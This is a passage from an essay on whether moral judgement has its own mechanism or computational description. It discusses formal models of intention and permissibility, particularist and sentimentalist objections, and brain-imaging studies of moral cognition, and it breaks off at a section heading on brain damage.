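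A defender of the moral faculty could say that something still has to combine the belief, the act and the death into a verdict. Greene would answer that this is also a general ability. He points out that the brain pathways that represent the value of options in moral judgement also seem to do so when people weigh risk against reward.

### A formal model built from general parts

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) turned some of these ideas into a working model in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. The model computes how likely an observer is to find an act permissible, given what the agent did and whom it affected.

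The model represents the agent's decision as a diagram of her options, their effects, and how much she values each effect. In the model, she chooses the plan with the highest expected value. An effect counts as intended if removing it from the diagram would change her choice. If we remove the death of the man on Denise's side track, she still throws the switch, so she did not intend his death. If we remove the rescue of the five people, she has no reason to throw it, so she intended to save them.

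Ned turns the train onto a loop, where hitting a man stops it from reaching the five. His plan would fail without the collision but would work just as well if the man survived it. The model therefore classifies the collision as intended and the death as unintended, much as Mikhail's rules do in Frank's case.

Observers don't usually know what an agent wants, so the model generates many possible combinations of desires and norms, predicts what an agent with each combination would do, and discards those that don't match what she did. It uses the remaining combinations to estimate how probable each intention is. For instance, if someone diverts a train from one stranger towards two, she most likely wanted to kill the two. If the one person was her brother, she may simply have followed a norm of putting loved ones first. Participants judged the act highly impermissible in the first case and permissible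 in the second. The model can therefore account for family ties, which Martin criticised Mikhail's rules for leaving out.

The final step combines the probability *h* that the agent intended harm with the number *n* of lives saved minus lives lost:

permissibility = w × L(7 × (0.3 − h)) + (1 − w) × L(0.3 × n)

L(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *w* is the weight given to intention. Suppose that *w* is one half and an act saves five people but kills one, so that *n* is 4. The result is 0.79 if the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent intended harm, and 0.39 if the observer thinks the chance is 90%. Unlike Mikhail's rules, this formula allows for degrees.

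Everything before the final step could also explain behaviour that has nothing to do with morality, such as which road a driver takes. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) used a similar approach for moral judgements about visual scenes, combining people's everyday understanding of physics with their understanding of minds. If models like these are right, very little of moral judgement is specifically moral. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put the possible norms and the value of each life into their model themselves, so it doesn't explain how people acquire these standards or how an argument might change them.

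### What makes a moral problem demanding

Moral problems can also be hard in the same way as other problems. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault propose two measures of how demanding a moral problem is. *Breadth* is the number of people or groups that someone considers separately, plus the number of connections between them. *Depth* is how many steps ahead she follows the consequences.

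Their simplest formula for the effort that thinking takes is αb + βbHᵖ, where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth, and the other letters are constants. If α, β and *p* are all 1, someone with 60 units of effort available can follow a problem of breadth 10 for five steps, but one of breadth 20 for only two.

They illustrate both measures with a social network of two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. A moderator can punish the extremists alone or punish the connector too. Over two steps, punishing all three scores −0.088 and punishing only the extremists scores −0.297, where higher is better. Over ten steps, resentment has time to build up, and punishing all three scores −0.715 while punishing only the extremists scores −0.581. A moderator who looks only two steps ahead therefore picks the wrong option. So does one who looks far ahead but treats the extremists and the connector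 as a single group, because she can't punish some of them without the others.

Kanwal and colleagues conclude that people with the same values can disagree because they divide their limited effort differently between breadth and depth. This fits the general-purpose view, since planning a railway timetable also involves breadth and depth. But Kanwal and colleagues assume in their calculations that we already know how good each outcome is, so they measure only the work of applying a moral standard, not of finding or revising one.

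### Several small moral modules

People could also have several moral mechanisms without having a single moral faculty. In 2004 and 2007, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that evolution has prepared people to react quickly to a few kinds of situation. Their later list of these moral foundations covered harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They suggested that a module, or a family of modules, might underlie each foundation. One module, for example, might have evolved to respond to the suffering of a person's own child, and might also respond to baby seals. In their account, cultures then build different virtues on the same foundations.

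The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland criticised moral foundations theory in 2011. They argued that neither genetics nor neuroscience supported the claim that the foundations were innate. They also thought Haidt and Joseph used "module" so loosely that the term explained very little, and they saw no principled reason for choosing these five foundations over others.

Haidt and Joseph replied that by "innate" they meant organised before experience, not fixed. They said psychologists could usefully describe the foundations before anyone knew how the brain produced them, and that their theory didn't depend on a strict notion of modules.

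This is a reasonable defence of the theory as psychology, since chemists also classified the elements before they understood atoms. But it weakens the case for separate moral mechanisms. Without a commitment to modules, the theory is mainly a list of things people tend to moralise, and Greene could accept that list. General learning might produce strong reactions to harm and disloyalty because children in every society encounter both. To show that a foundation has its own mechanism, Haidt and Joseph would need evidence that the mechanism does little else.

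### Whether moral judgement could still have its own description

If Greene is right, moral judgement has no separate mechanism or process, because the procedures that produce it are also used for many other tasks. It might still have a separate description, since rules can describe the combined output of several general mechanisms. The model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues provides such a description for a small set of cases.

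Greene claims that morality has a single function, by which he means a purpose. This doesn't guarantee that moral judgement has a separate computational description, which would have to specify a function in Marr's sense, one that pairs each case with a verdict. Knowing that morality promotes cooperation doesn't tell us whether Ned may turn the train.

Greene is also cautious about how much such descriptions can explain. Psychologists have found that people distinguish acts from omissions, but he regards findings like this as hints about the underlying mechanisms. Someone who reads about the footbridge case has to imagine the man on the bridge and the five people on the track, and assume that a man who is pushed will fall. Scientists know little about how brains assemble thoughts like these.

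He compares moral psychologists to sailors, who need to understand the weather but can manage without atmospheric physics. Long-range forecasters need the physics too. Similarly, a few rules about intention and numbers of lives may be enough to predict judgements about trolley cases, where the experimenter has stipulated all the facts. To predict what someone will think about abortion, we would probably need to know how she understands and reasons about persons, bodies and responsibility.

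## The view that moral understanding cannot be written as a procedure

Greene is cautious about rules for moral judgement because scientists still know little about how people think. Some moral philosophers have a more basic doubt. They believe a morally wise person understands something nobody could write down as a procedure, however much scientists learned about her brain.

### The kind person and the code

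In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) starts with a kind person, who reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it. A lioness defends her cubs by instinct, but the kind person acts for a reason, which is that she sees what the situation requires. McDowell compares this sensitivity to perception.

Kindness has to be more than a tendency to spare people's feelings. Suppose that returning a tenant's deposit will upset the landlord's partner. A kind person has to be able to tell that the tenant's right to the money is what matters here, so kindness depends on fairness. McDowell thinks that all the virtues depend on one another in this way, so that a good person has one complex sensitivity rather than several separate ones.

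Her judgements can be explained as deductions only if her whole view of how to live could be stated as a set of principles. On that explanation, she knows the principle that people should comfort friends in distress, notices that Dan is in distress, and concludes that she should comfort him. McDowell finds it implausible that any adult's moral outlook could be stated this way. However carefully she wrote down her principles, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. She needn't have changed her mind, because the written principles never contained everything she thought.

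A defender of codes will say that she should write a longer one. McDowell thinks people insist on this because they assume that nobody can judge consistently without following a rule that could be stated. He attacks the assumption with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has been told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fitted the rule his teacher meant, but it also fitted a different one. (Saul Kripke later turned this example into a sceptical puzzle about what anybody means by a rule.)

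McDowell accepts that real pupils will write 1,002. He thinks our confidence in them rests on what people share, including a sense of which things are similar, and that imagining a mental mechanism that keeps them following the rule adds nothing to that confidence. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we have no special reason to distrust moral judgement for depending on it too.

This argument removes one reason to think that a moral code must exist, but it gives no reason to think that none does. People can state the rule for adding 2, and machines follow it, whatever our confidence in the pupil is based on. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) points out that such an argument would apply wherever people use concepts or reason at all. A follower of Kant could readily accept it if it left Kant's supreme moral principle as secure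 as a basic rule of logic. McDowell's case that morality in particular can't be codified therefore rests mainly on the observation that people keep finding exceptions to moral codes.

### Seeing which fact matters

McDowell has a separate argument about whether moral evaluation can be isolated from the perception of facts. A woman misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. We can explain this by her concern for her friends and her awareness that this one needs comforting. But she may have had other concerns, such as keeping a promise to the host that she would come. McDowell thinks that one fact about the situation stands out to her as the one to act on. He denies that she has a ranking of her concerns, fixed in advance, that settles every such conflict. Anyone who hoped to assign numbers to her concerns would need at least such a ranking.

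He adds that once a fully virtuous person sees what virtue requires, she no longer counts the competing considerations as reasons to do otherwise. A brave woman, for example, takes account of how grave a danger is when she works out whether courage requires her to face it. Once she sees that it does, she no longer regards the danger as any reason to run away. Someone who still wants to run and has to resist is showing self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue.

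Opponents reply that this "perception" must combine a plain fact that anybody could register with a desire that gives the fact its force. McDowell accepts that the woman's motive can be divided into her awareness that her friend needs comforting and her concern for her friends. But he asks what desire could turn "my friend is in trouble" into "that is what matters here". Concern for her friends isn't enough, because she might have comforted her friend out of concern while thinking that she ought to be at the party. The only candidate left is her entire conception of how to live. But if that conception can't be codified, nobody can say what it is without describing how she sees particular situations, so it can't be separated from her perception of them.

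This is a serious problem for the kind of moral faculty that Hauser and his colleagues described, which takes an account of who did what and why and returns a verdict. In McDowell's view, much of moral thinking is deciding what belongs in that account. This step is easy to miss in trolley experiments because the experimenter has already chosen which facts to mention. Participants aren't told about the weather or what Denise had promised to do that afternoon. A faculty that depends on this selection is like a tax file that needs someone else to decide which of an employee's circumstances count as pay, and so leaves out the hardest part of the job.

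### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, developed the doubt about principles further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes absolute moral principles from contributory ones. An absolute principle against breaking promises would make every broken promise wrong. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other features of the act may outweigh it. The philosopher W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, thought that morality rested on several contributory principles.

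Dancy rejects even these as a basis for morality, because he thinks that a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another. If a walk would give somebody pleasure, that is a reason to go. But if a man enjoys tormenting a dog, most people would say that his pleasure makes the act worse.

Particularists call this the holism of reasons and find it outside morality as well. When something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Particularists also have moral examples for most of the features that Ross's followers rely on. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but that hardly makes it a better act. If someone has promised not to keep her next three promises, it is hard to say that each of those promises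 still gives her a reason to act.

On this view, people can still learn from experience. Someone who knows the word "and" can understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without deriving both uses from one core meaning. Likewise, an experienced moral judge knows many ways cruelty can matter. She learns from earlier cases what might matter in a new one, but she can't infer from them that it must.

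Holism is compatible with exact rules, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a theory on which goodness is non-malicious pleasure. If that theory were true, pleasure would count in favour of the walk but not in favour of tormenting the dog, and one short rule would cover both cases. Tax works in a similar way. An employee may owe nothing, 200 or 400 in tax on a bonus of 1,000, depending on the rest of her pay, but the rules for working out the amount can still be written on a page.

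Particularists answer that the list of exceptions to a moral rule of this kind would never end. A promise gives a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, or unless somebody extracted the promise by force, and so on. They add that even a complete list would not be the reason for acting. A woman returns a book because she promised to, not because nobody threatened her into promising. This seems right about her reasons, but a description of moral judgement can include any condition that affects the verdict, whether or not it is a reason.

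To rule out such a description, a particularist has to claim more than holism. The philosopher Selim Berker identified the extra claim in 2007. He considers a function that takes all the reasons in a situation, along with the side each one is on, and returns the verdict. He thinks particularists are committed to saying that nobody could express this function in a finite way. He also thinks this commitment undermines their position, because if there is no statable way in which considerations combine, it becomes unclear what it means to say that one "counts in favour" of an act.

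### "Cruel", "brave" and similar words

Philosophers call "right", "bad" and "ought" thin terms because they evaluate an act without describing it in much detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "kind", "courageous", "tactful", "selfish" and "cruel" as thick terms, which both evaluate and describe.

McDowell and others deny that "cruel" can be split into a description, such as "causes needless suffering", and a judgement that such acts are bad. We might expect this split if moral thinking could be separated from factual thinking. A system with no values could then find the acts that fit the description, and a moral system could condemn them. But a surgeon may cause terrible pain without being cruel, and a father may be cruel by saying nothing when his daughter shows him her drawing. The word "needless" doesn't help, because deciding what suffering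 is needed already involves evaluation. Someone who had no idea why people object to cruelty might memorise a hundred examples and still be unable to classify the next one.

Philosophers call such concepts shapeless. According to *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), this means that the actions a moral concept applies to have nothing in common at the natural, or non-moral, level. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) aims to clarify the related view that thick concepts are "irreducibly thick".

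Shapelessness can be a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that the meaning of "cruel" includes no description of what cruel acts have in common. Someone who knew which acts were cruel might still discover what they share, as chemists discovered what samples of gold share. The strong claim is that there is nothing to discover. A separate description of moral judgement is impossible only if the strong claim is true, and the examples of the surgeon and the father don't establish it. "Furniture" is also hard to define in other terms, although it isn't a moral word.

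Some philosophers doubt that thick words contain an evaluation. Pekka Väyrynen suggests that someone who calls a film "lewd" only implies disapproval, because people who don't disapprove usually choose a phrase like "sexually explicit". On his account, description and evaluation can be separated. His explanation is more convincing for "lewd" than for "cruel", which has no neutral equivalent in English.

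Even on the weak reading, thick concepts make it harder to say where moral thinking begins. A witness who reports that a guard was cruel to a prisoner seems to be reporting what she saw. If she perceives the cruelty without first forming a neutral description and then judging it, her account of the facts already contains moral evaluation before any later process uses it.

### The argument from learning

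In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) defend the opposite view. (Jackson and Pettit are the philosophers who defined moral words by their place in a network of accepted claims.) The paper begins with how factual information changes our verdicts. We hear that somebody broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict.

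So verdicts depend on descriptions, and people learn to make verdicts from examples. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts right or wrong, and later applies these words to new acts. If right acts shared no descriptive pattern, she could only memorise the examples, and it would be a mystery how she and other people agreed about the next case. Since people do learn to apply moral words to new cases, Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern. They also appeal to what they regard as a platitude, that a word applies to something because of how that thing is.

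McDowell had drawn a different conclusion from the same fact about learning. A pupil sees a few examples, hears some explanation of why each was the thing to do, and then handles new cases by herself. McDowell thinks her achievement becomes more puzzling if we suppose that she has guessed a universal formula her teachers couldn't state. He prefers to say that this sort of teaching can extend the sense of similarity in human beings, who share a nature and ways of living.

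The two explanations are closer than they look. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need the pupil's verdicts to follow a pattern, but she doesn't have to know a formula for it. McDowell says that she responds to similarities, and a similarity that a finite brain can detect repeatedly is a pattern of some kind. He can still maintain that only creatures with human concerns can see it. Jokes are probably like this. Nobody has found what all funny remarks have in common, apart from their effect on people with a human sense of humour. That effect is a natural fact, but a full description of it might have to include a description of the people. If moral words work in the same way, they follow a pattern, but that pattern may be no simpler to describe than the clerk who deducted whatever tax seemed fair to him.

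### Skill without stated rules

The philosopher Paul Churchland offers an account of how a brain could follow a pattern without containing a rule. In *Rules* (2015), he objects that theories of moral knowledge have nearly always been about rules. Many social animals also know what other members of their group will and won't accept, though they have no language in which to state a rule. His earlier paper, *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998), used artificial neural networks to reconstruct moral thinking and connected the results with Aristotle's idea of virtue.

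As training adjusts the connections in such a network, it learns to group similar cases around a typical example, or prototype. A person trained in this way recognises a betrayal much as she recognises a face. Churchland thinks that quoting rules seldom settles arguments about abortion. Each side tries to get the other to see the early fetus as more like something familiar, such as a defenceless person or a cluster of cells.

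Even a tiny network can treat reasons in the way Dancy describes. Let *p* be 1 if someone enjoys what he is doing, and let *s* be 1 if it makes another creature suffer. Otherwise each is 0. One further unit, *h*, takes the value 1 only when *p* and *s* both do. The network then scores an act by this sum:

score = p − s − 3h

Enjoyment raises the score of an act that hurts nobody from 0 to 1, but lowers the score of an act that causes suffering from −1 to −3. The network would also give −3 to a dentist who likes her job and sometimes hurts her patients, so it needs more inputs and more units like *h*. After training on enough examples, it might have millions of connections, and nobody could summarise them in a code of conduct.

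There may therefore be no short set of moral rules even if a computation produces every moral judgement. McDowell and Dancy give some support to the claim that no short set exists, but their examples don't rule out such a computation. A complete list of the brain's connection strengths would literally be a set of rules. A patient person with no moral feelings could use it to calculate moral judgements by hand, starting from signals in the eyes and ears. Moral judgement would then be codifiable, but no one could live by the code or learn much from it.

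McDowell could accept most of this. He allows that scientists might find a physiological mechanism that explains why a pupil will write 1,002 after 1,000. But he imagines a pupil who writes the right numbers while feeling that habit has taken over from his reason, so that he no longer feels he is going on in the same way. Scientists could use such a mechanism to predict this pupil's numbers too. McDowell argues that predicting what someone will write doesn't capture his understanding of what he is doing.

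Churchland's account is also more of a research programme than a finding. It explains how moral skill could exist without stated rules, but some skills that feel like perception, such as hearing that a sentence is ungrammatical, may still depend on rules.

### When the feeling is the judgement

Prinz, a sentimentalist, would object that all these descriptions leave out the emotion that is part of a moral judgement. On his view, a man who judges that a theft was wrong has a negative emotion towards it, typically anger if someone else was the thief and guilt if he was. The emotion plays the same role in his thought as the word "wrong" plays in the sentence "The theft was wrong", rather than being evidence he consults before reaching a verdict.

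Prinz asked roughly twenty students about a man who says that smoking marijuana is wrong, but who feels no anger when his friends smoke it and no shame when he smokes it himself. About nine in ten thought that the man really considered it acceptable. Prinz recognises that this result shows what people treat as a sign of moral conviction, not what conviction is. He also points to psychopaths, who feel little guilt and often fail to appreciate what is wrong with their actions.

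A rationalist can suggest instead that moral emotions follow moral judgements, much as someone who concludes from statistics that smoking is dangerous may then feel anxious when she lights a cigarette. The anxiety is not part of her conclusion. There also seem to be moral judgements without emotion. A tired magistrate who has heard dozens of burglary cases may call another burglary wrong without feeling anything. Prinz can say that she is still disposed to feel anger or guilt about burglary, but then he has to accept a weaker connection between judging and feeling, or treat her verdict as a different kind of judgement from ordinary ones.

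Even if Prinz is right, and nobody could extract an unemotional procedure for moral judgement and connect it to the emotions afterwards, a computational account can still include emotions. Crockett's model already includes an aversion that reduces the weight of bad prospects. A fuller theory could specify which acts make a person angry or guilty, given what she believes about them. It would describe her moral judgements without reproducing the emotions involved.

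### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the book gives in response, and passes them back. The book is so good that his replies read like those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

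We can adapt Searle's Chinese room to moral judgement. A woman with no moral sensitivity reads about what people have done, in a language she understands. She follows a book of rules and writes down "wrong" or "permissible", and her verdicts exactly match those of a wise person. She knows what verdict the book prescribes, but she doesn't seem to think that anything is wrong. McDowell would say that nobody could write the book. On an objection like Searle's, the book could exist, but using it would not amount to judging.

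The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the computational theory of mind reply that the man might then be carrying out a second mind's thinking without sharing its thoughts. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

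Isolating moral thinking may not require settling this dispute. Searle's argument is about what someone achieves by carrying out a procedure. It doesn't show that no such procedure exists or that one can't be written down. A calculator gives the right answer to 19 times 103 whether or not it understands multiplication. Similarly, if "right" refers to a definite function, as Yudkowsky claims, anything that computed that function would give correct moral answers, even if it cared about none of them. Searle's objection would matter to someone who wanted a system to make moral judgements of its own, not just report correct ones.

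### What the objections would rule out

Prinz's objection is the only one in this debate that bears directly on whether moral judgement has a separate mechanism. People get angry at traffic and feel disgust at rotten food, so if anger and disgust are part of moral judgement, some of the brain areas that produce it are also involved in much that has nothing to do with morality. McDowell and Dancy make no claim about where in the brain anything happens.

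The idea that moral thinking is a separate process is much harder to defend if McDowell is right. Such a process needs a few definite links to the rest of the mind, most obviously one where it receives a neutral account of the facts and returns a verdict. But on his view, the person's moral outlook has already shaped that account, and almost anything she knows may turn out to be the fact that matters. Prinz's view adds to the difficulty, since moods, bodily states and personal relationships all affect the emotions. Holism alone is not a problem for a separate process, because the small network handles it with one extra unit.

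A separate description of moral thinking is impossible only if the function from reasons to verdicts has no finite expression, or if cruel acts have nothing in common that anyone could discover. These strong claims are hard to reconcile with the fact that people with finite minds learn moral words from a limited number of examples. The weaker claim that no usable code captures moral understanding is much more plausible, and it allows for a very long description. We can't tell from Churchland's networks whether such a description could leave out the rest of the person, because the connections that let someone recognise cruelty may be the same ones she uses to recognise pain, jokes and faces.

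## Whether moral judgement runs on machinery of its own

The early reader of Yudkowsky's used the example of the program that prints every prime as it counts to question whether moral evaluations have their own machinery. He asked why anyone should think they do, when they come from a brain that evaluates everything else as well.

He first proposed a test for which evaluations are moral. Suppose everyone has a program in their head for evaluating actions, and can apply it to imagined situations where the people have such programs too. To test an evaluation, we change only the program of the person acting in the situation. The evaluation is moral if it stays the same whatever program we give that person.

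For example, Maria sees a man kick a dog and thinks he shouldn't have. She would still think so if she imagined that he saw nothing wrong with kicking dogs, so her evaluation is moral. She also thinks he chose well when he ordered pistachio ice cream, but she would change her mind if she imagined that he hated pistachio, so that evaluation isn't moral.

The test counts some evaluations as moral that aren't. For example, giving away a queen for nothing is a bad chess move whatever the player thinks of it. The test also misses some moral evaluations. Many people think it is wrong to act against one's own conscience, and whether an act does that depends on the agent's standards. But the reader's argument works with any test that picks out moral evaluations.

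On his definition, they are a special kind of personal preference. We can pick them out from the rest, much as we can underline the primes in the program's printout. But the program produced 7 the same way it produced 8, by adding 1 to the previous number. Special outputs therefore don't show that a special process produced them.

The counting program does nothing with its primes, but people treat moral evaluations differently from their other preferences. Maria may want the man punished for kicking the dog, but not for his taste in ice cream. To do this, she has to be able to tell which of her evaluations are moral, just as a program that printed primes in red would need a step to test for them. That step could be small, and it could come after the evaluating is done. So the reader's argument removes one reason to believe in a separate moral process, but only evidence about minds and brains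 could show that there isn't one.

### Moral and non-moral material in the scanner

Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain as a sign of which regions are working harder. The whole brain is always active to some extent, so researchers give people two tasks and look for regions that are more active during one than the other. If the tasks differ only in that one is moral, the extra activity should come from moral thinking.

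In 2001, Jorge Moll and colleagues scanned the brains of ten people as they silently judged sentences right or wrong. Some sentences were moral ("We break the law when necessary") and others were factual ("Stones are made of water"). Later experiments compared responses to pictures of assaults and war with responses to pictures of wounds and dangerous animals. The researchers tried to match the two sets for emotional impact or for the number of people shown. Moral material repeatedly produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain.

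It is very hard to find two sets of material that differ only morally. A sentence about breaking the law makes people think of lawbreakers, their motives and their victims, but a sentence about stones doesn't. *Where in the brain is morality?* (Young and Dungan, 2012) reports that the regions that responded to moral material were mostly ones that also process emotion or support theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. The researchers had tried to exclude both as distractions.

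In 2001, Greene and colleagues gave two groups of nine people 60 dilemmas and compared brain activity during "personal" moral dilemmas, such as shoving a man off a footbridge, with activity during "impersonal" ones, such as diverting a train. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with emotion, which became early support for Greene's two-process theory. But comparing moral dilemmas with each other shows only how they differ, so if one mechanism handled them all equally, its activity would cancel out.

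FeldmanHall, Mobbs and Dalgleish combined the two approaches in *Deconstructing the brain's moral network*. They scanned 38 people who made 24 decisions, half moral and half non-moral, with each half split evenly between hard and easy. One hard moral decision was whether to smother your crying baby to save the rest of your family from soldiers. An easy one was whether to help an injured child by the roadside. The easy non-moral decisions included whether to leave walnuts out of a recipe if you dislike them.

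Hard moral decisions increased activity in the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, above and behind the ears, and reduced it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Easy moral decisions did the opposite. Experimenters who used only hard dilemmas could therefore conclude that moral thinking happens in a different place than those who used only easy ones. Even in this study, the moral and non-moral scenarios weren't fully matched, because participants found the moral ones more emotional.

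A study by Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017) bears on the claim that moral evaluations are a kind of preference. The researchers scanned people while they considered moral claims, preferences and facts. Moral claims and preferences both activated the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is higher up on the brain's midline, but moral claims and facts had no activity in common. When the researchers compared individual statements, the overlap between moral claims and preferences seemed to arise because both make people think about minds. Two kinds of judgement can both involve thinking about minds without one being a kind of the other, so the overlap supports Yudkowsky's reader less than it first appears to.

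### Only moral judgements, and all of them

Young and Dungan concluded that no brain region had emerged as a candidate for purely moral work, whereas other fields had candidates to debate, such as the fusiform face area for faces. Pascual, Rodrigues and Gallardo-Pujol (2013), in *How does morality work in the brain?*, surveyed dozens of studies and found many regions that recurred, but likewise none that was used only for morality. They suggested that moral thinking might differ from other thinking in its content rather than its circuits.

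Young and Dungan also considered the possibility that the inputs to moral judgement are not specific to morality but the step that combines them is. They compared this step to judging how much a glass holds. People use the glass's height and radius, which determine its volume by a particular formula (πr²h), but nobody infers from this that the brain has a volume faculty. Similarly, a person could combine information about a harm, its cause and an intention into the verdict "wrong" using the same process she uses to combine any other information. This is the prime-number argument applied to the moral faculty proposed by universal moral grammar.

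On one view, a uniquely moral part of the brain would have to handle only moral judgements, and all of them, from assault to disloyalty. In *Is Morality Unified?*, Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2011) looked for something common to several kinds of wrong. In a brain scanner, 38 adults read short stories and judged whether the main character had done wrong. Fourteen stories were about physical harm, 14 about dishonesty and 14 about disgusting sexual acts, and another 14 were morally neutral. The researchers chose moral stories that had divided opinion in a pilot study, where between 30% and 70% of people called each act wrong.

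The three kinds of wrong produced quite different activity:

| Kind of wrong | Regions more active than for neutral stories | What people also use them for |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Supplementary motor area, inferior parietal lobule, superior temporal sulcus | Understanding and imagining actions |
| Dishonesty | Temporoparietal junction, posterior cingulate cortex | Working out what others think |
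| Sexual disgust | Amygdala, temporal pole, anterior insula | Emotion |

Only one cluster, about three quarters of a cubic centimetre in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, responded to all three. It also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that participants had judged not to be wrong, and other researchers have found it active when people think about themselves, about others or about something ambiguous. Parkinson and colleagues concluded that it was not the location of a moral faculty.

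The region's response to acts judged "not wrong" is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a moral faculty would have to run whichever verdict it returned. The region's other uses are better evidence. But the experiment could also have missed a moral faculty. Participants had to judge the neutral stories too, so if one mechanism produced every verdict, it would have been active throughout and the comparison wouldn't have revealed it. Parkinson and colleagues recognised that this prevented them from isolating moral reasoning. They did show that the material people judge affects brain activity far more than the verdict does. Within each category, they found no significant difference in brain activity between "wrong" and "not wrong" verdicts, though they had too few stories to detect a small one.

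### Patterns that set moral judgement apart

Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, made a closer comparison. They scanned 64 people while they rated short descriptions of bad behaviour. Some described moral violations, such as cheating on a test, and others only breaches of social norms, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. Moral violations produced more activity in a network that included the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction and the posterior cingulate cortex. A computer model could also identify which kind of moral violation a person was judging, such as unfairness or disloyalty, from the fine pattern of activity.

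The researchers took these results to show that moral judgements have something in common but are also diverse. However, UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* reports that the common network overlapped strikingly with the regions for theory of mind. The participants also took longer over moral violations, so they may have been thinking harder about what the people involved were trying to do. The differences between kinds of violation could come from the material the participants judged, just as a scan can reveal whether someone is looking at a house or a face because the two look different.

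People don't usually rate vignettes one after another, so Chen et al. (2025) scanned people who were simply watching a feature film. The researchers sorted the film's moral content into four dimensions: virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. Each dimension had its own pattern of brain activity, but all four involved the temporoparietal junction. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from asking people for verdicts. The finding doesn't settle whether the shared activity is moral, since viewers also have to work out what the characters are thinking to follow the plot.

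The strongest evidence for a distinct neural signature comes from a preprint by some of the same researchers, *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*. Hopp, Youk and colleagues trained a model on the scans of 64 people to predict how wrong each person would rate an act, from 1 to 4. They then tested it on three new groups, totalling 87 people, at two American universities and one Dutch one. The overall correlations between predictions and ratings were 0.60, 0.49 and 0.42, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean the model was useless.

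The model's output barely correlated with how bad people felt when they looked at upsetting pictures (0.04) or how disgusted they felt (0.03), so it didn't just detect unpleasant feelings. This is hard to explain if judging an act wrong is nothing more than feeling bad about it. However, part of the contrast may arise because the model had learned from written vignettes rather than pictures.

The model did not always rank the vignettes within one category correctly, for example by predicting which betrayals people thought were worst. It did so in all four groups only for violations of sanctity, such as degrading behaviour. Some failures are to be expected with so few vignettes in each category, but the model may partly have learned to recognise kinds of story that people tend to rate harshly.

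Even if the signature detects wrongness, its predictions relied on activity spread across much of the brain, so they provide no evidence of a separate mechanism. We could record the electrical activity of the computer that runs the patched payroll program and train a model to estimate each employee's tax from the recordings. The model might do very well, although no step in the program calculates the tax. Similarly, a signature shows that the brain's activity contains information about wrongness, but the brain may have no procedure devoted to producing that information.

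### Pooling the studies

Many of these experiments are small, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses. Sevinc and Spreng (2014) combined 40 studies, 22 in which people made explicit moral decisions and 18 in which they only saw or read something that provokes moral emotions. Both kinds of study showed activity in the default network, a set of regions that people use when they remember, imagine the future or think about other people. *The neural correlates of moral decision making*, a 2016 meta-analysis, compared judging other people with deciding what to do oneself. It found activity common to both along the brain's midline and in the left temporal lobe, and more widespread activity when people made their own decisions.

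*Modular morals* considered whether people have several special-purpose mechanisms for cooperation, one general mechanism that learns moral rules, or a mixture of the two. Its pooled evidence favoured the mixture. The researchers then looked for links between 607 people's moral values and the amount of grey matter in different parts of their brains, but no link survived statistical correction. This second result is weak evidence about the processes behind moral judgement, because two people can use the same process and value different things.

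Pooling small studies reduces chance variation, but it can't remove a flaw that the studies share. If moral stories nearly always involve more people and more emotion than the stories they are compared with, a meta-analysis of forty such comparisons will reliably find the brain regions that respond to people and emotion. Some questions also have few studies to pool. A systematic search in October 2024 found only eight suitable brain-scan studies that directly compared judgements of intentional and accidental harm.

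The scans also have limited resolution. Parkinson and colleagues divided the brain into small cubes, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Neurons involved only in moral judgement could be scattered among other neurons, and no comparison of this kind would reveal them. The evidence is therefore much stronger against a large moral region than against a separate process, which needn't occupy a region at all.

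### Damage and disruption

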